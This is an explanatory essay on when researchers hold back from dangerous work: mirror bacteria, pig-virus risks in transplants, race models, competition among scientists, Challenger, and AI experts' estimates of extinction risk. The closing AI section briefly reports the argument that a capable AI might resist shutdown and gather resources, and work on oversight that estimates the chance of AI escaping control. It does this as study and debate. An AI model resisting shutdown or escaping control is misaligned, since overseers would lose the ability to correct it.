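Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Both have the same atoms joined in the same order, but rotating one never makes it match the other. Chemists call this property chirality. With few exceptions, living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components, and nobody knows why.

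A cell with every such molecule reversed should work as well as an ordinary one, because its parts would still fit each other, though they would fit badly with the molecules of other living things. A laboratory might produce such a cell, but evolution could not, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, December 2024) explained why this would be dangerous. The immune system recognises bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and many of its receptors might not bind to reversed shapes. To make antibodies, it usually has to cut an invader's proteins into pieces and display them, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. If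 it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply unchecked. They would not need the specialised traits that most germs use to invade a particular host, so a single strain might infect people, animals and plants.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them. Although mirror bacteria would have less to eat because many nutrients are also left- or right-handed, *Escherichia coli* and many other bacteria grow well on nutrients that have no handedness, and engineers could probably enable a mirror strain to live on ordinary glucose.

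The 38 scientists gave no probability, but wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They also rejected the use of weakened bacteria, the precaution that had reassured biologists at Asilomar in 1975, because once somebody had made a weakened mirror bacterium, others could remove its safeguards fairly easily. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. McCarty and Moorhouse write in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the 300-page technical report released with the scientists' article warned that mirror organisms could drive vulnerable species to extinction.

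### How would-be builders changed their minds

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and settled on mirror bacteria. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said that everybody at the meeting "thought this was cool" (Ornes 2026, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). That year the foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to make mirror cells (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

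Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but the prospect seemed too remote for anyone to study closely. Glass recalled that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting. The chemists making large mirror molecules and the biologists trying to build cells also knew little about each other's progress.

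Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began investigating the danger with money from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. In February 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, and none of them could reassure him. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Kate Adamala, a member of the group who had shared the 2019 grant, said she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks first. Glass said he "started feeling ill" when he realised where 20 years of his work might lead.

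The researchers were arguing against their own research plans, so self-interest is a poor explanation for their change of mind. But a scientist quoted by Science Media Centre España complained that scientists create a challenge, warn of its risks and then propose solutions under their own leadership. Coefficient Giving also helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises much of the discussion. These concerns are a good reason for people outside this circle to test the biology, though they do not show that it is wrong.

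### What the sceptics say

The best-known critic is Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror proteins and DNA. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) writes that his group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest anyone had reported. A bacterium contains hundreds to thousands of different components, many of them harder to make. Nobody has even used parts taken from living cells to assemble an ordinary cell that can reproduce itself.

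Adamala and her co-authors also think mirror life is at least a decade away, so its distance matters for when to make rules but tells us little about how dangerous it would be. Other objections concern the danger itself. Some of the sugars on the surface of cells, called glycans, already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and the immune system recognises both, so it might notice a mirror bacterium better than an isolated mirror protein. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* describes new modelling in which natural cells outcompete mirror cells in the wild. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that harm from mirror organisms was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity.

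These are good reasons to doubt the worst predictions, but a bacterium that competes poorly for food in soil might still thrive inside a body, where it would have fewer competitors. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group, ran simulations in which few existing antibiotics worked on mirror bacteria. Its biosecurity expert, Paul-Enguerrand Fady, told Ireland that the next thing to check is whether the immune system would detect them. Researchers can test the immune response to mirror molecules without making a mirror cell.

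Zhu and others also worry that restrictions would hold back useful research. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones and provoke a milder immune response, so dozens are under development as drugs. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, as saying "we should not restrict research too early". Adamala and her colleagues wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell, but they proposed no new limits on this kind of drug research.

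The mirror ribosome is a harder case. Cells make proteins in ribosomes, and a mirror version could make mirror drugs much faster than chemists can. Zhu has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016. Adamala would stop short of making a mirror ribosome, because she thinks the rest of the path to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward once one existed. Even Ellington suggested at a workshop in September 2025 that the ribosome might be a red line, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

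Zhu proposes a later checkpoint, when someone builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts. He expects that there would still be time to make rules then, but that depends on how many mirror parts chemists have already made. Adamala and her co-authors point out that once biologists know how to build an ordinary cell from synthetic parts, they could build a mirror one in the same way. Developing mirror ribosomes before then would leave less time to make rules.

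### From a warning to a ban on funding

Participants at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025 signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and Washington. The Washington workshop, which the National Academies held at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, did not seek a consensus. One participant thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk, while another wanted clear technical milestones at which work would stop.

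Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, said they would not pay for research aimed at mirror organisms. The British public funder UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026), WHO saw few benefits in mirror life "beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambitions". In a March brief quoted by United Nations University, the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers called the risks from mirror molecules low and those from self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high".

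Ireland reported in February 2026 that Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium. The American ban on federal funding came five months later. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that work on laws and treaties start now because both take so long. Matthew Nicotra, who co-wrote the strategy, also signed the *Science* article, so the two documents are not fully independent.

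### The virus in the pig

Xenotransplantation is the transplanting of organs, tissue or cells from one species to another. Surgeons have long been short of human organs, and pigs could help because they breed quickly and have organs of about the right size. But a transplant carries living animal cells past the skin and gut, and the patient takes drugs that weaken the immune system, so a pig virus would have an unusually good chance to adapt to people. HIV, which descends from a chimpanzee virus, had spread widely before doctors noticed it.

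Farmers can keep many infections out of a herd, but not porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs), because every pig inherits the viruses' genes in its DNA. In *Infection of human cells by an endogenous retrovirus of pigs* (1997), Clive Patience, Yasuhiro Takeuchi and Robin Weiss reported that PERVs released by pig kidney cells could infect human cells in a laboratory dish. This did not show that a patient would catch the virus or could pass it to another.

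That October the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put trials with pig tissue on hold. It let them resume once their sponsors had tests for the virus and plans to monitor patients, which for some trials took only months.

In *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation* (1998), Fritz Bach, a Harvard immunologist who worked on xenotransplantation himself, and eight colleagues called for a moratorium until the public had taken part in deciding whether to go ahead. They argued that the usual ethics of medical trials did not fit, because a dying patient can reasonably accept a small risk of infection in return for a new organ, but cannot accept it on behalf of everyone else who might be infected. Other transplant specialists, led by David Sachs, called for "caution, but no moratorium" in the title of their reply. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly recommended a moratorium in 1999, but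 the FDA kept to its case-by-case approach.

The Swiss drug maker Novartis stood to gain a lot from more transplants, because it sold a leading drug against organ rejection and owned Imutran, a British firm that was breeding genetically modified pigs as organ donors. Imutran led the most important safety study, with scientists from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In *Search for cross-species transmission of porcine endogenous retrovirus in patients treated with living pig tissue* (1999), Khazal Paradis and colleagues tested 160 patients and found no sign of infection, although some still had pig cells in their blood years later.

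The company had a stake in the answer, but government scientists shared the work. The bigger weakness was the number of patients. By the rule that critics applied to Ron Fouchier's laboratory accidents, seeing no infections in 160 people lets one be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below:

3 ÷ 160 ≈ 1.9 per cent

At that limit, 10,000 transplants a year could still cause about 190 infections. Many of the 160 patients had only brief contact with pig tissue, when doctors passed their blood through it outside the body. The study suggested that easy transmission was unlikely, but it could not rule out rare transmission to someone who lived with a pig organ for years.

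Immune rejection probably delayed whole-organ transplants more than the call for a moratorium did, because the human immune system destroys an unmodified pig organ within minutes or hours. By the time gene editing allowed the organs to survive longer, it had also given researchers a way to disable the virus. In 2015, researchers including George Church, who later signed the warning about mirror life, disabled all 62 copies of PERV in a line of pig cells. In 2017, his collaborators reported live pigs with no working copies.

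Screening can still miss ordinary infections. In January 2022 surgeons in Maryland gave David Bennett a pig heart, and he died two months later. Doctors found that the heart carried a pig cytomegalovirus that screening had missed, though they saw no sign that it had infected anyone else. In 2025 the FDA cleared two companies, United Therapeutics and eGenesis, to run trials of pig kidneys. The eGenesis pigs have disabled PERVs, whereas the United Therapeutics pigs still carry working copies. Regulators now appear to treat PERVs as a risk to monitor, and the public never made the decision that Bach had wanted it to make.

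### What made it easier to stop

The scientists who gave up mirror bacteria lost very little money. No company was selling a product that needed them, and chemists can make mirror drugs without them. Scientists agree least about whether to give up the mirror ribosome, which might have real commercial value. Companies had already invested in pig organs, and a regulator had to order that pause. Both cases fit the suspicion that researchers find restraint easier when little money is at stake, though two cases cannot prove it.

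Success was also a long way off. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that creating mirror microbes would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. A biologist who gives up a goal that distant is not about to lose a Nobel Prize to a rival. The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 gave up more, because their technique already worked. In xenotransplantation, doctors already had patients enrolled, and people could see the harm from each month of delay.

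Few groups could have continued the work alone in either case. No laboratory can yet make a mirror cell, and the scientists who wrote the warning do not believe anyone is trying to. Several of them work in China, so the agreement spans rival countries. But it will become easier for others to try as mirror molecules become cheaper to make. In the 1990s, only a few companies bred pigs suitable for transplants, and each needed a hospital and a regulator's permission to use them.

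Officials can inspect a transplant programme because the pigs, surgeons and patients are in known places. Mirror research would be easier to hide, though anyone attempting it would need unusual ingredients. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), Church wants to track purchases of those ingredients. There is a precedent for this in a group of companies that make DNA to order, which has screened customers' requests for dangerous sequences since 2009.

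Researchers could also learn about the pig virus gradually, by testing patients and stopping if one became infected. Nobody can test a complete mirror bacterium without first creating the possible danger, so Adamala and her colleagues have a stronger case for a ban than Bach had, even though their evidence is more speculative.

### How common is restraint?

Matthijs Maas's Verfassungsblog post *Paths Untaken* (2022) lists many possible cases of restraint, and AI Impacts has also collected cases. Both are good evidence that people don't always build whatever they can. American physicists also showed restraint when they withheld fission papers in 1940. But neither source can show what share of dangerous projects people abandon, because dropped ideas leave few records.

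Many of the entries also have little to do with catastrophe. For example, Korzekwa's work for AI Impacts drew on medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, but these mainly endanger the volunteers. Countries have turned away from nuclear power because it was expensive as well as because people feared it, and the two reasons are hard to separate.

Barbara Geddes warned against studying only successes, and studying only abandoned technologies creates the same problem. Someone who does this may find public alarm or a cautious regulator in every case and conclude that these stop dangerous work. But pig organ transplants faced both, and surgeons now perform them.

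## Does competition make research communities accept more risk?

Competition makes scientists hurry and do less careful work, at least in structural biology, where economists have measured it. No comparable study has measured whether it makes them accept a chance of catastrophe, so the evidence comes from mathematical models, a laboratory game and studies of smaller harms. Some of this evidence suggests that researchers can take too much risk even when nobody is trying to win.

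### A race in which the winner sets the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful artificial intelligence, though they thought the model would fit other technologies too. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

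score = c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At enmity 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If Arthur Compton really said that Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of humanity, his enmity was below 1 even in a race with Hitler.

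Each team's capability is random, with every value from 0 to a maximum, µ, equally likely. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, because dropping every precaution raises a team's score by only 1. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two teams with enmity 1, µ is 2, and their capabilities turn out to be 1.5 and 1.1. The danger depends on what they know:

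- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point. But it would also add a 1 per cent chance of disaster to the half of all races that the team would have won anyway, so it would gain nothing.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** In equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25 per cent chance of disaster.
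- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The weaker team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so it would give up almost all its precautions to win, which would bring its score close to 1.1. The stronger team can stay ahead only if its safety is no higher than its lead of 0.4. The chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

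| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more knowledge raise the risk here, and less enmity lowers it. Reducing enmity to 0.5 cuts the two-team risks from 33 to 19 per cent and from 42 to 23 per cent.

These results do not always hold. If µ is 10 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. When skill matters little and enmity is low, knowing everyone's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own.

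Much of the danger in the model comes from its assumptions. Teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other, and a team with enmity 1 considers a disaster no worse than losing. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. That was not true in the race to make human insulin, which Genentech won with a method that was safer than its rivals' and needed less containment.

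### When rivals can respond to each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the assumption that teams choose only once. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

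Both firms race when this danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a firm in the lead eventually pauses until safety or its rival catches up. In between, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

Suppose, in a simple version of the model, that the chance of disaster stays constant while the firms race, and that racing makes their profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than keeping pace with safety would. Both firms then do better by racing forever unless the chance of disaster is at least about 10 per cent a year. Physicists calculated far smaller odds for colliders. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would not stop these firms, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the losses to society.

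The two models differ on the effect of knowing a rival's capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the earlier model, nobody can respond to a rival's moves, so learning that a rival is close only gives the leader a reason to cut corners. Openness is therefore more likely to help when firms can watch each other continuously and react.

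Another model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), finds that when the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates competition from two other reasons for going fast, which are impatience and the fact that some of the harm from a disaster falls on others. An impatient developer would hurry even without rivals, so speed alone is poor evidence of competition.

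### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away. The more often they chose the unsafe option, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

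The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. In their fullest analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high after a rival's unsafe choice.

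The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead seemed to make players more careful, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move. They also found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the experiment needs repeating.

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't be used to measure the effect of competition. Players who acted unsafely also endangered only themselves, as in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race. The results suggest that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but they provide little evidence about how people treat risks to everyone else.

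### Scientists racing to publish

Hill and Stein studied the work of real scientists, analysing 20,434 protein structures that researchers had deposited in a public archive between 1993 and 2018. They judged the quality of each structure by measures such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect. To estimate how important each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the result, using facts available at the time, such as the species the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

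They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking with proteins at the 10th. The more promising proteins were about 60 per cent more likely to involve a race between teams, though only about one in ten did. Scientists finished work on them more than two months sooner, but the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that is a drop from the 50th percentile of quality to about the 24th.

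Promising proteins might be harder to solve. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that cared less about being first and aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Only 19 per cent of these groups' structures appeared in a publication, compared with 83 per cent of other scientists' structures. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the groups' work on promising proteins should have suffered just as much as other scientists' did.

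The quality of the genomics groups' work suffered less than that of other scientists' work. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein regard as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition. The genomics groups also spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them. On the least promising proteins, where there were few rivals, the two groups' work was about equally good.

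These groups also had different goals from ordinary laboratories, so the comparison is imperfect. Hill and Stein therefore asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and randomly told each one that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told that a rival was very likely planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but scored only 3.4 per cent lower on a list of checks, such as repeating key experiments. A survey of 8,237 scientists across ten fields gave broadly similar results. Only about a tenth of the structural biologists Hill and Stein contacted replied, and people may promise more checks than they would carry out.

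Scientists hurry even though losing a race harms them less than these reactions might suggest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that losing teams received less attention but were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, so the prize is not all-or-nothing.

These results don't measure safety. A scientist who skips some proofreading may still follow safety procedures, and the small drop in planned checks suggests that scientists are more willing to spend less time than to be less careful. Other teams also recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, at an estimated cost of between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, but repeating the work can't undo a catastrophe.

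### Ten careful laboratories

Danger can grow with the number of groups even if none of them wants to win. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step too often, because the person who most underestimates the harm can take it alone. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may be the bidder who overestimated the item’s value.

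Suppose ten laboratories are considering an experiment that nobody should do, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one does it is:

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40

If ten laboratories decide independently whether to run an experiment, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will make that mistake. If at least six of the ten had to approve the experiment, the chance of wrongly running it would be only about 3 in a million.

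Both figures depend on the mistakes being independent. If all ten laboratories relied on the same flawed paper, they would tend to make the same mistake, and both figures would be close to 5 per cent. Scientists in the same field read the same journals and trust many of the same people, so the true figures probably lie in between.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would defer more to the group. But a group can also be wrong to hold back. According to a critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle.

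In practice, the effect of optimism about danger is hard to separate from that of competition. The French physicists of 1939 were optimistic about the danger and also afraid of losing credit. The plan to date papers without printing them addressed only the fear of losing credit, so a team that simply thought the danger was small would still have had little reason to keep quiet.

### How danger becomes routine

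An organisation can also come to accept more risk without a rival. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. On an unusually cold morning, rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The accident is the best-known case of engineers getting used to a danger, though it did far less harm than a regional catastrophe or a pandemic would.

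After studying the records and interviewing people involved, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA had gradually come to treat O-ring damage as normal, a process she called normalization of deviance. She rejected the common explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to their schedule. Engineers first found damage to an O-ring in 1981. As more damage appeared on later flights, they analysed it, decided that there was still enough margin, and classified the risk as acceptable under NASA's normal procedures. Each safe return made the next damaged seal look like a familiar problem.

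The evening before the launch is the hardest part of the story for Vaughan's argument to explain. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. She argues that NASA was asking for the kind of technical proof it always expected, and that the engineers did not have it. The engineers had also accepted the same joint on earlier flights.

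She accepted that the schedule mattered. In her view, pressure to launch had become so routine that people no longer noticed how it affected their judgement. This is convincing about the years before the accident, but less so about the last evening, when several engineers recognised the danger and their managers overruled them.

People may accept a risk because it has become routine, but only if they have taken it repeatedly. This could explain the eighth release of stored energy at Windscale, but not the Trinity test, which nobody had done before. Where a risk has become routine, removing a rival would probably not be enough to make people careful again, because they would already think of the danger as normal.

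### Rivals who were not there

Competitive pressure depends on what researchers believe about their rivals, and those beliefs may be wrong. In Hill and Stein's survey, structural biologists thought there was a 57 per cent chance that someone else was working on a project of medium importance, and a 72 per cent chance for an important one. In the archive, the share of structures that had involved a race ranged from about 6 to 10 per cent. Some scientists therefore probably hurry to beat competitors who do not exist. The figures are not strictly comparable, however, because the survey covered "very similar" projects and the archive shows only races to solve the same structure.

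Governments have made the same mistake with weapons. Belfield and Ruhl describe two examples in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). In one, many American experts in the late 1950s thought the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, so they pushed for a crash programme. According to Daniel Ellsberg's memoir, a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles and the American total at about forty. The Army and Navy had doubted that there was a gap, but officials sidelined them and kept information about the Soviet forces secret for years.

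The other example is the German bomb. Belfield and Ruhl think that American scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew, but that better intelligence could have reduced the need for one. That may be true of 1942, but the project continued in 1945 without a German rival. Better intelligence probably has more effect before a government has spent the money and found other uses for the weapon.

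A commentary in War on the Rocks describes three Cold War studies that grew out of related doubts among officials and scholars. They worried that seeing the arms race as each side reacting to the other's last move had led to deeply flawed American policy.

Researchers can rush to beat a rival even when the rival is imaginary, so these mistakes do not show that competition was unimportant. They suggest that checking what a rival is doing can sometimes reduce the pressure without an agreement. Such checking may be harder with software than with missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake progress in artificial intelligence fairly easily, and that others might then spend heavily trying to match it.

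## Are AI developers accepting a risk of the same kind?

Some of the people building advanced artificial intelligence say it could kill everyone, and the odds they give are thousands of times higher than any that physicists gave for a burning atmosphere or a collider disaster. Other leading researchers put the chance near zero. The feared catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, caused by superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Few researchers think such a system exists yet, but several companies are competing to build one.

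### What AI researchers say the odds are

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, after three years of training models there and at its rival OpenAI. In a post reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but gave no probability. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised by such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job", presumably meaning Coxon's time at Anthropic.

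Other insiders did give numbers, including Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Nautilus quotes his view that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within the next decade. That implies an expected loss of over 800 million lives, compared with nearly 7,000 at the limit that Arthur Compton supposedly set for the atomic bomb. In a later post, quoted in HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, Hubinger added that he thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

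Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance of everyone dying at about 50 per cent. He did not expect anyone to narrow that estimate to below 10 or above 90 per cent before humanity had either survived or died out. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

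These people know the technology well, but their figures are personal judgements, and they are not a random sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that it used its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. People who think AI might kill everyone are presumably more likely to join a safety team.

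AI Impacts has surveyed a much wider group four times since 2016. It asks authors at leading AI conferences for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results. The median answer to this question was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given very high figures. Other respondents saw a version limited to the next 100 years or one about human inability to control AI. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance above 10 per cent.

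AI Impacts carried out the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that, across all three versions, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

Only about a tenth of the 19,874 researchers invited responded, and the results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 per cent from an audience at Harvard that answered nearly the same question. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts survey because those companies now publish less.

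The answers also depend on how questions are worded. Respondents thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't give even odds to every occupation being automated until 2098. If two such similar questions can produce answers 56 years apart, a median of 10 per cent for extinction is only a rough indication of concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

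Other surveys give lower or less comparable figures. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions a forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent. It also describes a panel of 272 experts who judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the panel counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so its estimates are weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

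### Those who reject such figures

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "completely deluded". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize with LeCun, are both deeply concerned about AI.

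*Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* reports why LeCun says he does not fear AI. He thinks language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have no real understanding of the world, so companies will not reach superintelligence by making them larger. He also thinks the urge to dominate is a product of human evolution and does not come with intelligence. He expects engineers to give AI systems specific goals and build in safeguards. He suspects that company leaders spread alarm so that governments will restrict freely available models, which would leave a few firms with a profitable monopoly. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger.

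Many researchers share at least part of LeCun's first argument. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, in which 52 per cent thought human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough, but 22 per cent thought such AI already existed. Even if LeCun is right about language models, his argument is mostly about timing, because someone may find a design that works better. He has founded his own company and wants AI researchers to try a different approach.

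His second argument is more important, since it would apply to any design. Häggström gives the usual reply that a very capable AI system might resist people who tried to stop it even if it had no urge to dominate, because staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. LeCun's answer depends on the safeguards working. Aircraft became safe because engineers learned from crashes, and if AI developers can learn from failures in the same way, he has good reason for confidence. The people who warn of extinction think that a single failure could kill everyone, leaving no chance to learn from it.

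The charge of commercial motives is harder to assess. LeCun himself called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", though warnings that frighten customers could still lead to regulation that favours the company. He also has a commercial interest, because his company would benefit if investors lost faith in language models.

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* raises a different objection. It accepts that AI might be dangerous but calls for better evidence, and argues that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against extinction. The severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability, so analysts should examine capability, likelihood and consequences separately. The warning is fair, because an expected loss can be enormous even when the probability is a guess.

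The surveys also suggest that extinction is not most researchers' main concern. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named it as their main worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. A person can think a 10 per cent chance of extinction is realistic and still worry more often about misinformation.

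### The "Compton constant"

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, took a first step towards calculating the probability that powerful AI escapes human control, which they proposed calling the "Compton constant". One co-author, the physicist Max Tegmark, had earlier estimated the risk of cosmic disasters with Nick Bostrom. The paper calls the story behind the name apocryphal and gives Compton's limit as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's article.

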